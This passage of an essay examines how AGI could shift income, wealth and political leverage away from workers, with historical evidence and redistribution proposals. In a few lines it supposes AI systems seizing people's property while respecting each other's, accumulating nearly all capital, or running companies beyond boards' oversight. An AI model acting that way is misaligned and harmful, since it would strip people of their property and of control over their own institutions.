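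Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, questions whether returns would stay high. Fast progress makes existing machines lose value faster, and owners keep adding machines only if the income covers that loss plus what they could earn elsewhere. If investors want a 5% return, a machine that loses 8% of its value a year has to earn 13% of its price each year. A graphics chip that loses 30% a year, the estimate Trammell and Patel cite, has to earn 35%. Once extra machines earned less than that, owners would stop adding them. Capital's share of income might then settle at 60% or 70% instead of approaching 100%.

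Albrecht's result requires people to remain useful in ways that machines cannot fully replace. In Restrepo's model, that condition eventually fails because workers and compute become perfect substitutes. If scarce land stopped the growth of machines, the income would go to landowners, not workers. Albrecht's argument is more convincing for the transition than for the end point, but the transition could last for much of a worker's career.

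Millidge's argument also needs someone to receive the wealth that existing owners lose. Tabarrok's case for human labor assumes that people will own the AI systems and spend the gains on things other people make. AI systems cannot own anything unless lawmakers allow it. Until then, wealth that one person loses goes to another, perhaps the founder of a new company. Mowshowitz warns that if lawmakers did allow it, AI systems would end up with nearly all the capital, because they would be the best investors.

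A ban on AI ownership would protect people's legal ownership better than their control. A shareholder with stakes in thousands of companies has little reason to study any one of them, so managers already make most decisions. If AI systems managed these companies too fast for any board to follow, shareholders might still collect dividends but decide very little.

### What happened to Britain's landowners

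Millidge's historical example is the landed aristocracy. Landowners entered the Industrial Revolution owning most of the capital and controlling politics, yet their dominance faded within 100 to 200 years. British records support this, but the landowners lost their position late, and perhaps for a different reason.

The historian William Rubinstein found that the greatest landowners were richer than the richest businessmen until 1914 or later, according to the Economic History Society's *Britain's inter-war super-rich, the 1928/9 'millionaire list'*. That was more than a century after steam-powered factories began to spread. *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018* (Bond and Morton, 2024) uses probate records, which value what people leave when they die, and finds that hereditary peers' wealth began to decline only after the First World War. An article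 in The Conversation puts their average wealth at over £20 million in today's money in the first decades of the twentieth century and about £5 million later.

Industrialization left many landowners richer for a long time, even as industrialists narrowed the gap. Some had coal under their fields or owned the ground beneath growing cities. Others became company directors. Promoters liked to have "a lord on the board" to help sell shares, and a quarter of peers held directorships by 1896, according to the history blog richardjohnbr (2008). The new rich put little of their money into land. *Businessmen and land ownership in the late nineteenth century* (Nicholas, 2003) found that few of the 295 businessmen it examined owned land on a large scale, and that those who did kept only a small part of their wealth in it. By the late 1920s, landowners were a small minority of Britain's millionaires.

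In *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), Bond and Morton found no link between peers' wealth and farmland prices. They also found that the aristocracy's share of wealth shrank along with that of the rich in general, which suggests a cause that affected large fortunes of every kind. According to the paper, historians used to blame the decline on falling farmland values from the 1870s and on landowners' reliance on rents, lavish spending and disdain for commerce.

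War and taxation are the obvious possible causes of the fall in recorded wealth. The top rate of tax on estates rose from 8% in 1894 to around 80% in the 1950s. Bond and Morton think the higher rates reduced recorded wealth mainly by encouraging families to avoid the tax, for example by giving property away before death, so the records probably exaggerate the fall. The House of Lords also lost its veto over most legislation in 1911, and nearly all men could vote from 1918. The war makes it hard to separate these causes, but the timing fits a loss of political control at least as well as it fits Millidge's account, in which newcomers outgrew existing owners.

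The landowners also had time to adapt. An economy that grows 2% a year becomes about 19 times as large in 150 years. At 30% a year, that would take just over 11 years. Savers would have a decade to notice which assets were falling behind and move out of them, whereas landed families had several generations.

### Would governments still protect property?

All these forecasts assume that courts and governments keep enforcing ownership. A share is an entry in a register, and its owner relies on officials to respect the entry and on the police to enforce it. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares asserting human property rights against a superintelligent AI to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea.

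The best reason to expect people's savings to be protected is that the same property rules cover all owners. A billionaire who supports seizing pensioners' shares makes it easier for others to seize the billionaire's own shares. Governments that confiscate property also scare away lenders and investors. Mowshowitz mentions Guive Assadi's proposal to let AI systems own property so that they, too, have a stake in the legal system.

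Many people who produce little keep their property, most clearly retired people and wealthy heirs. Lawmakers have sometimes compensated owners even while abolishing the property itself. When Parliament ended slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, it gave the enslaved people nothing and set aside £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending, to compensate the slave owners, who were well represented among its members.

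Governments have also taken one group's property while protecting everyone else's. Henry VIII closed England's monasteries between 1536 and 1540 and sold much of their land to nobles and gentry, whose own property remained secure. Although American property law remained strong throughout, Native Americans lost about 90 million of their 138 million acres between 1887 and 1934. Most of this happened under a law that divided tribal land into private plots and opened the rest to settlers. Mowshowitz thinks AI systems could similarly respect one another's property while taking people's.

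Henry VIII's nobles could safely gain from the seizure of monastic property because they did not expect to become monks. Most voters expect to grow old, so they have a reason to protect pensioners. People who live on savings after AGI would be safer if those in power expected to need the same protection. Rich human owners might, but AI systems would not, and governments that no longer depended on their citizens' work and taxes would have less reason to protect savers.

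Economic usefulness did not always protect people either. Uganda's Asian minority ran much of the country's trade when the dictator Idi Amin expelled them in 1972 and gave their businesses to his supporters. The economy suffered badly, but this did not stop him. Taking property from people who contributed little would do less damage, so rulers would have even less reason to hold back.

Governments can also reduce people's wealth without seizing it outright. In 1933, President Roosevelt ordered Americans to sell most of their gold to the government at $20.67 an ounce. Early the next year the government raised the official price to $35, keeping a 69% gain that would have gone to the former owners. In Germany, inflation had wiped out the value of savings accounts and government bonds by late 1923, although nobody had confiscated them. Owners of land and factories kept much more of their wealth.

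Stronger property rights would protect large fortunes from the taxes that Trammell and Patel propose, but they would do little for the poorest half of the world's adults, who own very little. Even an average household in the poorer half of American households has more to gain than to lose from taxes on large fortunes, as long as voters like its members can still decide who pays.

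## What bargaining power is left if withholding work costs others little?

Voters can decide who pays only as long as those in power have to listen to them. Governments and employers listen to ordinary people partly because they would lose something if those people stopped working. If machines could do that work, people would need other ways to make their refusal to cooperate hurt governments and employers.

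### What a threat to quit is worth

A worker who threatens to quit can gain at most what losing them would cost the employer. Suppose an employee earns $60,000, and finding and training a successor would cost $15,000. The employer would pay a bonus of up to $15,000 to keep them. If a $5,000 machine can do the same job, the employer saves money when the employee leaves, so the threat gives the employee no leverage. Pay has the same limit in Restrepo's wage result, where a worker earns only what the replacement compute would cost.

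Strikes work because it is hard to replace everyone at once. Suppose a port takes in $1 million a day and pays 1,000 dockers $300 each. A strike costs the owners $700,000 a day in profit. Raising every docker's pay by $50 a day would cost them $50,000 a day, so a ten-day strike costs as much as 140 days of the raise. Now suppose machines can replace some of the dockers for $60 per docker per day, and the port's income depends on how much of the work gets done.

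| Share of the work machines can cover | Owners' profit on a strike day | What the strike costs them per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $700,000 |
| 50% | $470,000 | $230,000 |
| 80% | $752,000 | Nothing (they gain $52,000) |

The dockers' leverage disappears once machines can do about three-quarters of the work. It would last longer if some jobs were bottlenecks. If no cargo could move without the crane drivers, a few dozen of them could stop the whole port until machines could drive the cranes.

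American air traffic controllers overestimated how hard they were to replace. About 13,000 of them went on strike in August 1981, and President Reagan fired more than 11,000. Supervisors, military controllers and nonstriking colleagues kept most flights running, but rebuilding the workforce took years.

Governments also depend on people's work, because they raise much of their money from taxes on wages and need people to carry out their orders. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states must staff their security forces with people, who can refuse orders. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within days.

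One person's refusal to carry out an order rarely stops it. In 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, declined to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the country's leaders found other commanders who would. AI could remove even this weak check. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI systems, if their operators can control them, would not challenge an order out of personal conviction, and that AI surveillance could help a government stop a protest before it began.

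### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) asks what governments and companies would do once they no longer needed people. It argues that powerful organizations look after ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and because they can threaten an organization's hold on power, by voting or by revolt. Technology companies offered engineers free meals and laundry because competitors wanted to hire them too. Governments build schools, roads and reliable courts partly because these make citizens more productive and so increase tax revenue.

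Drago and Laine compare a government after AGI to a rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil instead of on taxes from its citizens. A rentier state gains little by educating people, since the resource brings in money either way. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would gain equally little. Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive to invest in people the intelligence curse.

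They expect the AI version of the resource curse to be stronger than the oil version. Oil runs out, which gives governments a reason to develop other industries, whereas AI keeps improving. Oil states also still need people for their armies and government offices. A country that taxed its AI companies to support its people might fall behind rivals that did not.

Drago and Laine also argue against relying on human-intrinsic work, such as teaching, for a living. Parents may well go on wanting human teachers, but the government would no longer have an economic reason to fund schools. In a shorter essay for TIME, *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?*, they call work most people's "primary bargaining chip" and doubt that a basic income could replace it.

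Some oil states take care of their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had one autocrat in power for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, argue that such differences arise mainly because some rulers face a credible threat of revolt and build welfare states to prevent it. Drago and Laine accept this but think the threat would not work after AGI, when surveillance and cheap drones could make a revolt hopeless.

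### What oil money does to governments

Political scientists have spent more than two decades testing whether oil makes governments less answerable to their people. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) reviews this work and concludes that oil tends to keep authoritarian governments in power longer. As of that review, no country with more oil and gas income than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960. Ross also cites an analysis that pooled 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil had a negative effect on democracy.

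Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, disputed the finding. Comparisons between countries can mislead because Saudi Arabia, for example, differs from Portugal in many ways besides oil. So they followed individual countries over time, using data from as far back as 1800. Countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources, and in many tests resources seemed to help democracy.

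*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reran Haber and Menaldo's analysis on the same data and concluded that they were right about the years before the late 1970s. Only four countries produced significant amounts of oil in 1949, and foreign companies kept most of the profit until governments nationalized the industry in the 1970s. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil did so at more than twice the rate of oil producers. This timing supports the theory, because oil began to hold back democracy when the money started to reach rulers.

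It also suggests that who collects the profits from AI would matter. Before the 1970s, a government whose oil profits went to foreign companies still had to raise money from its own people, but after AGI, a government whose AI profits went abroad would have little to tax at home.

Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, studied 36 countries whose oil output peaked and then fell for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them had become more democratic. Government revenue had fallen by about 10 percentage points of GDP, and pro-democracy protests had become more common. After 15 years, democracy scores were about nine points higher on a 100-point scale than the trend among oil producers predicted.

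This is the most direct evidence for Drago and Laine's mechanism, since rulers became more accountable when they lost money that did not come from their citizens. But the sample is small, and these countries remained much less democratic than those without oil. Other events could have coincided with the production peaks, though Andersen and colleagues think this unlikely.

Smith and Waldner argue in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that any curse is mostly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. The small states on the peninsula's eastern shore are in the data only because they survived as separate countries, and Smith and Waldner find no curse after correcting for this. Latin American oil producers have become democratic since the early 1980s, and Indonesia and Mexico, both major producers, replaced long-standing dictatorships at the end of the twentieth century. Schmoll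 and Swenson report in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* that researchers still disagree about whether a general curse exists, but that substantial evidence links oil wealth to more stable authoritarian rule.

Most of this evidence concerns how long autocracies last. The evidence that oil money destroys well-established democracies is much weaker. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compares 12 countries with composites of similar countries that had no oil shock. Democracy declined in the long run in most of the 12, but not in countries that were already highly democratic.

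### Norway kept working

Norway is the most famous of these exceptions. Its oil fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner at the end of September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). That is about $2.5 trillion, or roughly $440,000 for each of Norway's 5.6 million people. The fund is the world's largest sovereign wealth fund, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Norway Sovereign Wealth Fund Loses Over $30 Bn in 3rd Quarter* (2026).

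Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2011), in *Mineral Rents and Social Development in Norway*, attribute this success largely to the stable democracy, capable civil service and strong labor movement that Norway already had when oil production began in the 1970s. The labor movement wanted resource wealth to reach ordinary people. Most voters earned less than the average income, so they had more to gain from better public services than from tax cuts. Norway has expensive gasoline and good public health care, whereas politicians in many less democratic oil states keep gasoline cheap to please influential groups and neglect health care.

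Norwegians also kept working. The share of adults in the labor force rose from about 65% in 1970 to 80% in 2006 because many more women took jobs, helped by free or subsidized education and day care. Drago and Laine put oil's share of Norwegian state revenue at only about 30%, so the government still needed its citizens' work and taxes. Norway is good evidence that a strong democracy can share a windfall, but it doesn't show what happens when a government no longer needs its people.

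Sanders and Sandvik (2015) conclude in *Avoiding the resource curse?* that Norway still relies so much on oil and gas that it is hard to say whether it has truly avoided the resource curse.

### Did rulers share power because they needed people?

Drago and Laine argue more broadly that freedom and mass education spread largely because they made states richer and stronger. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive as they came to rely on their citizens for taxes and soldiers. Weapons are an early example. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of chariot-riding warriors had bronze weapons, and that elite dominated. Iron later armed whole armies of ordinary men, and power and wealth spread more widely, according to research that Drago and Laine cite.

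Modern wars offer some support too. Britain's electorate grew from about 8 million to 21 million in 1918, after a war in which many of its soldiers could not vote. Swedish campaigners demanded "one man, one gun, one vote". The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men too young to vote.

Rulers have often needed people badly and given them little or no political power in return. Prussia conscripted young men from 1814, yet for most of the following century its state elections gave the richest 5% or so of voters as much weight as the poorest four-fifths. Cotton planters in the American South depended on enslaved workers, who had no political rights.

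The blogger Fernando Borretti, in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, proposes that to have bargaining power, people need both a way to hurt the state, by violence or by withholding work, and the ability to act together. Medieval peasants grew all the food but were too scattered, poor and illiterate to organize. Soviet citizens could read and had modern communications, but the state watched and censored every channel they might have used. His account explains why being needed was not enough for either group, and it makes AI surveillance a threat even to workers whom nobody can replace.

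The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson put more weight on the threat of revolution. Elites facing an angry crowd can promise better pay, but the crowd knows they can break that promise once it goes home. The right to vote is harder to take back, so granting it can settle the conflict.

In 1830, crowds of English farm laborers smashed the threshing machines that were taking their winter work and set fire to barns and haystacks. The authorities hanged 19 people and transported about 500 to Australia. Parliament widened the vote two years later, but mainly to middle-class men, and most farm laborers could not vote until 1884. The riots gained the laborers some time, because many farmers went without threshing machines for years afterward.

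Political rights can also outlive the need that helped create them. Britain stopped conscripting men in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from people its army no longer needed. But both still needed those people as workers and taxpayers, and no modern democracy has yet reached the point where it doesn't need most of its people as soldiers, workers or taxpayers.

### Leverage without a job

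Full employment might not restore workers' leverage. Borretti considers an economy in which people move into Imas's relational sector and nobody is unemployed. A strike by all the podcasters, personal chefs and boutique fitness instructors would annoy customers, but the state would carry on. Services make up about 80% of France's economy, and Borretti argues that office workers there benefit because truck drivers and dockers can bring the country to a halt. Borretti admits that the argument is hard to test, because it predicts no visible loss of freedom until machines take over the last vital jobs.

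France's pension dispute suggests that strikes already give workers limited bargaining power. The government raised the pension age from 62 to 64 in 2023 despite months of strikes. It suspended the change in late 2025, when a minority government needed the Socialists' votes in parliament to survive.

People have several kinds of leverage that do not depend on a job.

| Source of leverage | What the other side can lose | What could weaken it |
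|---|---|---|
| Votes | Public office | Rigged elections, or decisions that elected officials do not control |
| Courts | Money, or the right to continue | Governments that ignore rulings |
| Consumer spending | Sales | Falling household incomes |
| Ownership | Control of a company | Founders who keep most of the votes |
| Permission to build | Time, and the cost of another site | A neighboring town that says yes |
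| Disruption | Order and output | Surveillance and automated policing |

Consumer spending and ownership depend on money, so people would lose leverage from them if their share of wealth fell, even if their savings kept growing. Votes and court rulings depend on officials respecting them. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia resisted the ruling, and federal troops forced most of the Cherokee out six years later.

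Disruption depends less on officials' goodwill. In late 2018, protesters in yellow vests blocked roundabouts across France until the government dropped a planned rise in fuel tax. Retired and unemployed people could take part as easily as workers, because the pressure came from blocked roads. Cheap surveillance and policing by machines would threaten this kind of leverage most directly.

### Voters who have stopped working

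Retired people are the best counterexample to the intelligence curse. Most of them will never earn a wage again, yet governments spend heavily on them. Social Security and Medicare, the American programs for old-age pensions and health care, account for about a third of the federal budget. Britain raises its state pension each year by inflation, average wage growth or 2.5%, whichever is highest. If governments invested in people only for an economic return, they would have little reason to make such promises.

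Voting explains part of this. About three-quarters of Americans aged 65 and over voted in 2024, compared with just under half of those aged 18 to 24. Older people also tend to own more, and baby boomers hold about half of American household wealth. Borretti gives their political power as a reason nothing dramatic might happen after AGI. In that scenario, the people with the jobs and the guns keep the system going because they do not want chaos.

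But retired people once worked, and most voters think of a pension as something its holder has earned. Governments are less generous to working-age people without jobs. A 1996 American law set a five-year lifetime limit on federally funded cash aid for poor families, and the number of recipients fell by more than half over the next five years, partly because jobs were plentiful. Voters might see a 25-year-old who had never found a job as more like those recipients than like a pensioner. But they might judge joblessness less harshly if most of their own relatives were out of work.

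Retired people also have allies who work. Their children would have to support them if the state did not, and nearly every official and police officer hopes to draw a pension one day. If AGI put most families out of work, far more people would vote for public support, but few of them could back up their votes by withholding work. They would also be asking for money from a small number of companies and owners whom the government could not easily replace.

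Greek pensioners have already been in a similar position. The country's lenders demanded spending cuts, and its governments cut pensions repeatedly from 2010 onward. In a referendum in July 2015, 61% of voters rejected the lenders' terms. About a week later the government accepted similar ones, because the banks were running out of cash and only the lenders could rescue them. The lenders did not answer to Greek voters. A small country that relied on foreign AI companies to run its hospitals and power grid could be equally unable to act on a vote.

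### The votes of November 2026

A more encouraging example came on November 3, 2026, when Americans voted on 41 local measures in 10 states to restrict data centers, by CNBC's count. Political Wire reported that voters sided against data centers in nearly every one. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to the news site Capital B. Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

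AI was also a newly prominent issue in the congressional elections. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity prices and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale. Democrats won both houses by wide margins. The newsletter Transformer wrote that AI seemed to decide few votes outside some local races and the ballot measures. It also reported that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well, which made strong AI legislation much more likely, though a bill would still need President Trump's signature.

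The local votes are good evidence that people can have power over AI companies without working for them. A finished $8.2 billion campus employs only 50 to 150 people, so a strike by residents could hardly stop one. Residents could stop it because developers need land and electricity and the law lets a community refuse.

A town's bargaining power, like a worker's, is limited by what it would cost the company to do without its consent. Suppose the next-best site for the campus would need $30 million of extra power lines. A town of 5,000 people could demand up to $30 million, or $6,000 per resident, before the developer preferred to move. If every town in the region refused, the developer would face a long delay. If its 140,000 chips had already arrived, leaving them idle would cost about $180 million a month in lost rent, at the $1.80 an hour each chip needs to earn. Towns that refuse together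 could therefore demand much more, though companies can also look abroad, as some already do in the Gulf states.

A government gains leverage over a data center's owner once the center is running, because the owner cannot move the building. Oil-producing countries used this leverage when they nationalized foreign companies' wells in the 1970s. It would not last as long with data centers, because chips wear out or become obsolete within several years and the owner can install the next ones elsewhere.

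These votes cannot show how much leverage people would have once machines could replace them. Most of the voters who had jobs were still hard to replace, politicians still relied on taxes from their wages, and human workers counted the ballots and will enforce the results. Residents were also asking companies to stay away, which is a smaller demand than a permanent share of the companies' income. A town that keeps out a data center could still lose paralegal jobs to AI running elsewhere.

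## Which policies would give people claims that last?

Blocking a data center gives a town's residents no income. People whose wages had collapsed would need money for decades from governments that might no longer depend on their work. A useful test of any policy is therefore whether it replaces wages with a claim people can still enforce after wages fall. Owners of stranded power plants have had such claims, and they have usually done better than the plants' workers.

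### What Germany paid to give up coal

In 2020 the German parliament passed a law to end coal power by 2038. The law promised €2.6 billion to RWE and €1.75 billion to LEAG, the two companies that mine and burn lignite, a soft brown coal. The lignite industry employed about 20,000 people, so the combined €4.35 billion was equivalent to more than €200,000 per worker. For the workers, the government set aside up to about €5 billion. Those who lost their jobs at 58 or older could draw a monthly payment for up to five years, until their pensions began. Younger workers mostly had to rely on new jobs that the €40 billion pledged to coal regions might create.

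The companies had stronger legal claims than the miners. After the government decided in 2011 to close nuclear plants early, the plants' owners sued, and in 2016 the Constitutional Court ruled that the state owed them compensation for part of their losses. The government later agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion. Coal companies could also threaten to sue, and they gave up that right in return for compensation. A miner had only an employment contract, which the company could end with notice, and courts do not treat a miner's future wages as property.

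German coal workers still did well by international standards, because their union sat on the commission that planned the exit and politicians feared losing votes in the coal regions. Workers with weaker allies get less. The main American program for people who lose their jobs to imports stopped accepting new applicants in July 2022, when Congress let its authorization lapse.

### Taxes after wages

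Any replacement for wages needs a source of revenue, and rich countries now rely heavily on taxing work. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a government could raise this way. As a share of national output, it is

s / (1 + ε × s)

where s is the labor share and ε measures how much less people work when taxes reduce their take-home pay. If ε is 0.5 and the labor share is 60%, the maximum is 46% of output. At a labor share of 29% it is 25%, about what American governments now collect from all taxes combined, and reaching it would take an 87% tax on wages. At a labor share of 10%, the maximum is under 10%. Output might have grown so much by then that revenue still rose in dollars, but a government that wanted to share the gains would have to tax something else.

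Korinek and Lockwood expect consumption to become the main tax base first. A constant consumption tax works like a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on existing wealth. With a 25% tax, someone with $100,000 in savings can buy $80,000 worth of goods. If they wait ten years, the tax still takes a fifth of whatever the savings have grown to, so it gives them no reason to save less. A yearly tax on investment returns takes a larger share the longer they wait.

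The United States would need a consumption tax of about 37.5% to replace all its other taxes. Poorer people spend a larger share of their income, so the tax would take a larger share of it unless the government paid some back. At a 25% rate, a person who spends $20,000 before tax pays $5,000 and one who spends $200,000 pays $50,000. If the government split the proceeds equally between them, each would receive $27,500.

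Taxes on rents would also become more useful. Taxing land, radio spectrum or satellite orbits does not reduce their supply. Korinek and Lockwood add monopoly profits and perhaps unique datasets to the list. But rents are hard to distinguish from rewards for risk. An AI company that earns 50% a year may have a monopoly, or it may be the one survivor of ten risky startups, in which case a very high tax would discourage future ones.

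Consumption taxes raise little if the owners of AI, or AI systems themselves, reinvest nearly everything. An owner with $100 billion who spends $10 million a year would pay only $2.5 million a year at the 25% rate. In that case, Korinek and Lockwood would tax the capital of AI systems directly. In their simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4% a year. Under another standard assumption about how people value future consumption, it is about 11%.

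Suppose AI systems own $1 trillion of capital that grows 20% a year before tax. A 4% annual tax on that capital brings in $48 billion in the first year and lets the capital grow 15% a year. An 11% tax brings in $132 billion but cuts growth to 7%. After about 14 years, the lower rate brings in more money each year. Both calculations assume a government can still make the AI systems pay. People would also have to trust it to pass the money on.

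### Owning capital or receiving its income

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* ranks the main proposals using the model described earlier, in which chips and robots become the scarce input once AI can do all essential cognitive work. Nearly all income then goes to the owners of those machines, and policies reduce inequality only if they reach that income.

| Policy | Does it change who owns capital? | Income inequality after full automation |
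|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital (everyone gets a stake) | Yes | Lower |
| Tax on capital or compute, paid out equally | No | Lower |
| Sale of permits to build compute and robots, paid out equally | No | Lower |
| Land or energy tax, paid out equally | No | Somewhat lower |
| Consumption tax, paid out equally | No | Somewhat lower |
| Token tax, paid out equally | No | Unchanged |

The policies in the top two rows can produce identical incomes. If one person in a group of ten owns capital that earns $100,000 a year, a 50% tax, split equally among all ten, leaves the owner with $55,000 and gives the other nine $5,000 each. Giving all ten people equal shares of half the capital produces the same incomes. But a new government can end the payments with one vote on the budget, while to take back the capital it would have to confiscate property from ten people.

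The paper adds that people must not be able to sell their stakes or accumulate other people's, because otherwise ownership would become concentrated again. This condition weakens the protection, because a stake that nobody can sell is less like ordinary property, and its value depends on the rules for paying out income.

The model also covers an economy in which AI systems accumulate capital alongside people. If the AI systems' capital grows faster, people's share of all capital shrinks toward zero. Measured inequality among people could fall even as they lost ground as a group, because the profits that used to make some of them rich would go to machines. A basic-capital scheme limited to human-owned assets would share out an ever smaller part of the economy, which is a reason to combine it with the tax on AI capital that Korinek and Lockwood describe. If AI systems stopped respecting property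 rights altogether, none of these policies would work.

### What $12,000 a year would cost

A fund that earns 4% a year after inflation needs $300,000 per adult to pay each one $12,000 a year forever. The United States has about 270 million adults, so the fund would need $81 trillion. All listed American companies were worth roughly $70 trillion at the end of 2025. Even if the government took over the whole stock market, including the shares in people's pension accounts, the fund would fall short. If AI doubled the return to 8%, the fund would need $40 trillion, still more than half the market's value.

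Paying the same sum out of taxes would cost $3.2 trillion a year, about a tenth of American output. No country has a permanent universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. In most experiments, people who received one worked about as much as before, so the strongest objection is the cost. Owners of capital also oppose the taxes that would pay for it and can move their money abroad.

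A later government could let a basic income lose value without repealing it. If lawmakers fixed the payment at $12,000 and prices rose 3% a year, it would buy $6,600 worth of today's goods after 20 years. Lawmakers could prevent this by linking the payment to total income from capital, but capital owners would have a strong reason to lobby against the link, since every increase would come out of their profits.

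### Alaska's dividend

Alaska runs the best-known public fund that pays citizens directly. Voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to put part of the state's oil income into a Permanent Fund, and since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings. Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state as it grows* (2026) reported that the fund had reached $91.9 billion in its latest accounts, which is about $153,000 for each of the nearly 600,000 people who get the dividend.

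Nearly 600,000 Alaska residents received a dividend of $1,000 each in 2026, plus $200 of energy relief, according to Newsroom America's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). The formula in state law would have paid about $3,800, News From The States reports. The gap began in 2016, when Governor Bill Walker faced a large budget deficit and vetoed about half of the money for dividends. Residents received $1,022 each that year, according to the Anchorage Daily News (2017). Three politicians sued, and the state's Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the governor. The court wrote that the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs", as quoted by iNFOnews.

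Legislators have fought over the amount every year since. Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed the full dividend in all eight of his budgets, and the legislature rejected it each time, according to the Juneau Independent. In April 2026 a state House committee put the $3,800 back into the budget. Paying it would have taken nearly half of a $3 billion savings reserve and required a three-quarters vote in both chambers, according to KYUK's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026). Three minority Republicans then joined the majority to remove the withdrawal from the reserve, according to KTOO's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026).

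Opponents of a large dividend have a serious case, because the money comes out of the same budget as schools and roads. Alaska has no state income tax, and the fund's $3.8 billion transfer supplied about two-thirds of the revenue legislators could spend freely. But cutting the dividend takes the same amount from everyone. A cut from $3,800 to $1,000 costs a family of four $11,200, which is 28% of a $40,000 income and under 3% of a $400,000 one. Keithley (2026), in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response*, adds that well-off households can fall back on other investments. Across the United States, the top fifth of households averaged about $10,200 in property income in 2024, and the middle fifth about $1,300.

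The constitution protects the fund's principal, which has survived, but it doesn't guarantee residents a dividend. Dunleavy asked for a constitutional amendment that would, and the Alaska Legislature's *SJR 23* (2026) page lists it as in the Senate's finance committee. An earlier attempt fell five votes short in the House. An opinion piece in the Peninsula Clarion argued that a guarantee would force the state to pay dividends before funding anything else, even when it could not afford both.

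### Accounts in each person's name

Governments can instead give people assets that they own individually. Britain tried this with the Child Trust Fund, which put at least £250 into an investment account for every child born from September 2002. To save money, a new government stopped the payments for children born from 2011 onward, but children who already had accounts kept them and could withdraw the money at 18.

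A 2025 US law provides $1,000 for each child born from 2025 through 2028. At 4% a year, that grows to about $2,000 by age 18. Reaching $300,000 by 18 would take about $148,000 at birth, or more than $500 billion a year for all American newborns. Even then, people who are already adults, such as a 45-year-old paralegal, would receive nothing.

Critics object that families can add their own money to these accounts, so the children of richer parents will end up with much more. A government could also tax withdrawals or restrict what the accounts hold. Even so, an account in a person's own name comes closest to what the German coal companies had, because the owner can go to court over its contents.

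### Public shares in AI companies

Governments could also collect shares in AI companies for a public fund. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* quotes OpenAI's proposal for a Public Wealth Fund, which would invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left open where the money would come from. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has separately suggested taxing companies above a certain value at 2.5% a year, payable in shares.

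If every listed American company paid that tax and the fund kept the shares, the public would own about 40% of the market after 20 years. At today's prices, each adult's share would be worth about $103,000 and pay about $4,100 a year. A tax on AI companies alone would raise far less. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on June 18, 2026, according to the LPE Project, a network of legal scholars on the left whose contributors claim the idea as their own. OraCore's *OpenAI's public wealth fund pitch could reshape AI gains* describes the act as a 50% tax on stock. Half of Anthropic, at its $1.5 trillion value, would be worth about $2,800 per adult and pay about $110 a year.

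Founders and investors would resist giving up their shares, and some might base their next company in another country. A public fund would also give the government a reason to want high AI profits, which could make it a more lenient regulator. If the fund grew large enough to pay for the state, officials would depend less on taxpayers, as in the oil states. Paying the dividends directly into accounts that people own would reduce that danger. A later government could still sell the shares and spend the money, as it could with any public asset.

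### Public compute

Public ownership of compute would give citizens a claim on the scarce machines themselves. A government could buy data centers, rent them out and share the income. But chips wear out quickly. At the earlier figures of $59,000 per chip and $1.80 an hour in rent, a citizen who owned one chip would collect about $14,800 a year after paying for electricity. Replacing the chip every five years would take $11,800 of that, leaving $3,000. If a glut pushed the rent down to $1, the income would not cover the replacement. Private cloud companies would object to a publicly funded competitor, and a government under pressure could stop buying new chips and let its stake disappear within a few years.

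The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed that countries cap the production of compute and robots, auction permits to build them, and put the proceeds toward a "Citizen's Dividend". Permits don't wear out, and builders pay before the machines exist, which makes the charge harder to dodge. Governments would have to agree on the cap and monitor it, and AI companies would object to any limit on their growth. A later government could destroy the permits' value by issuing more of them.

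### Land and tokens

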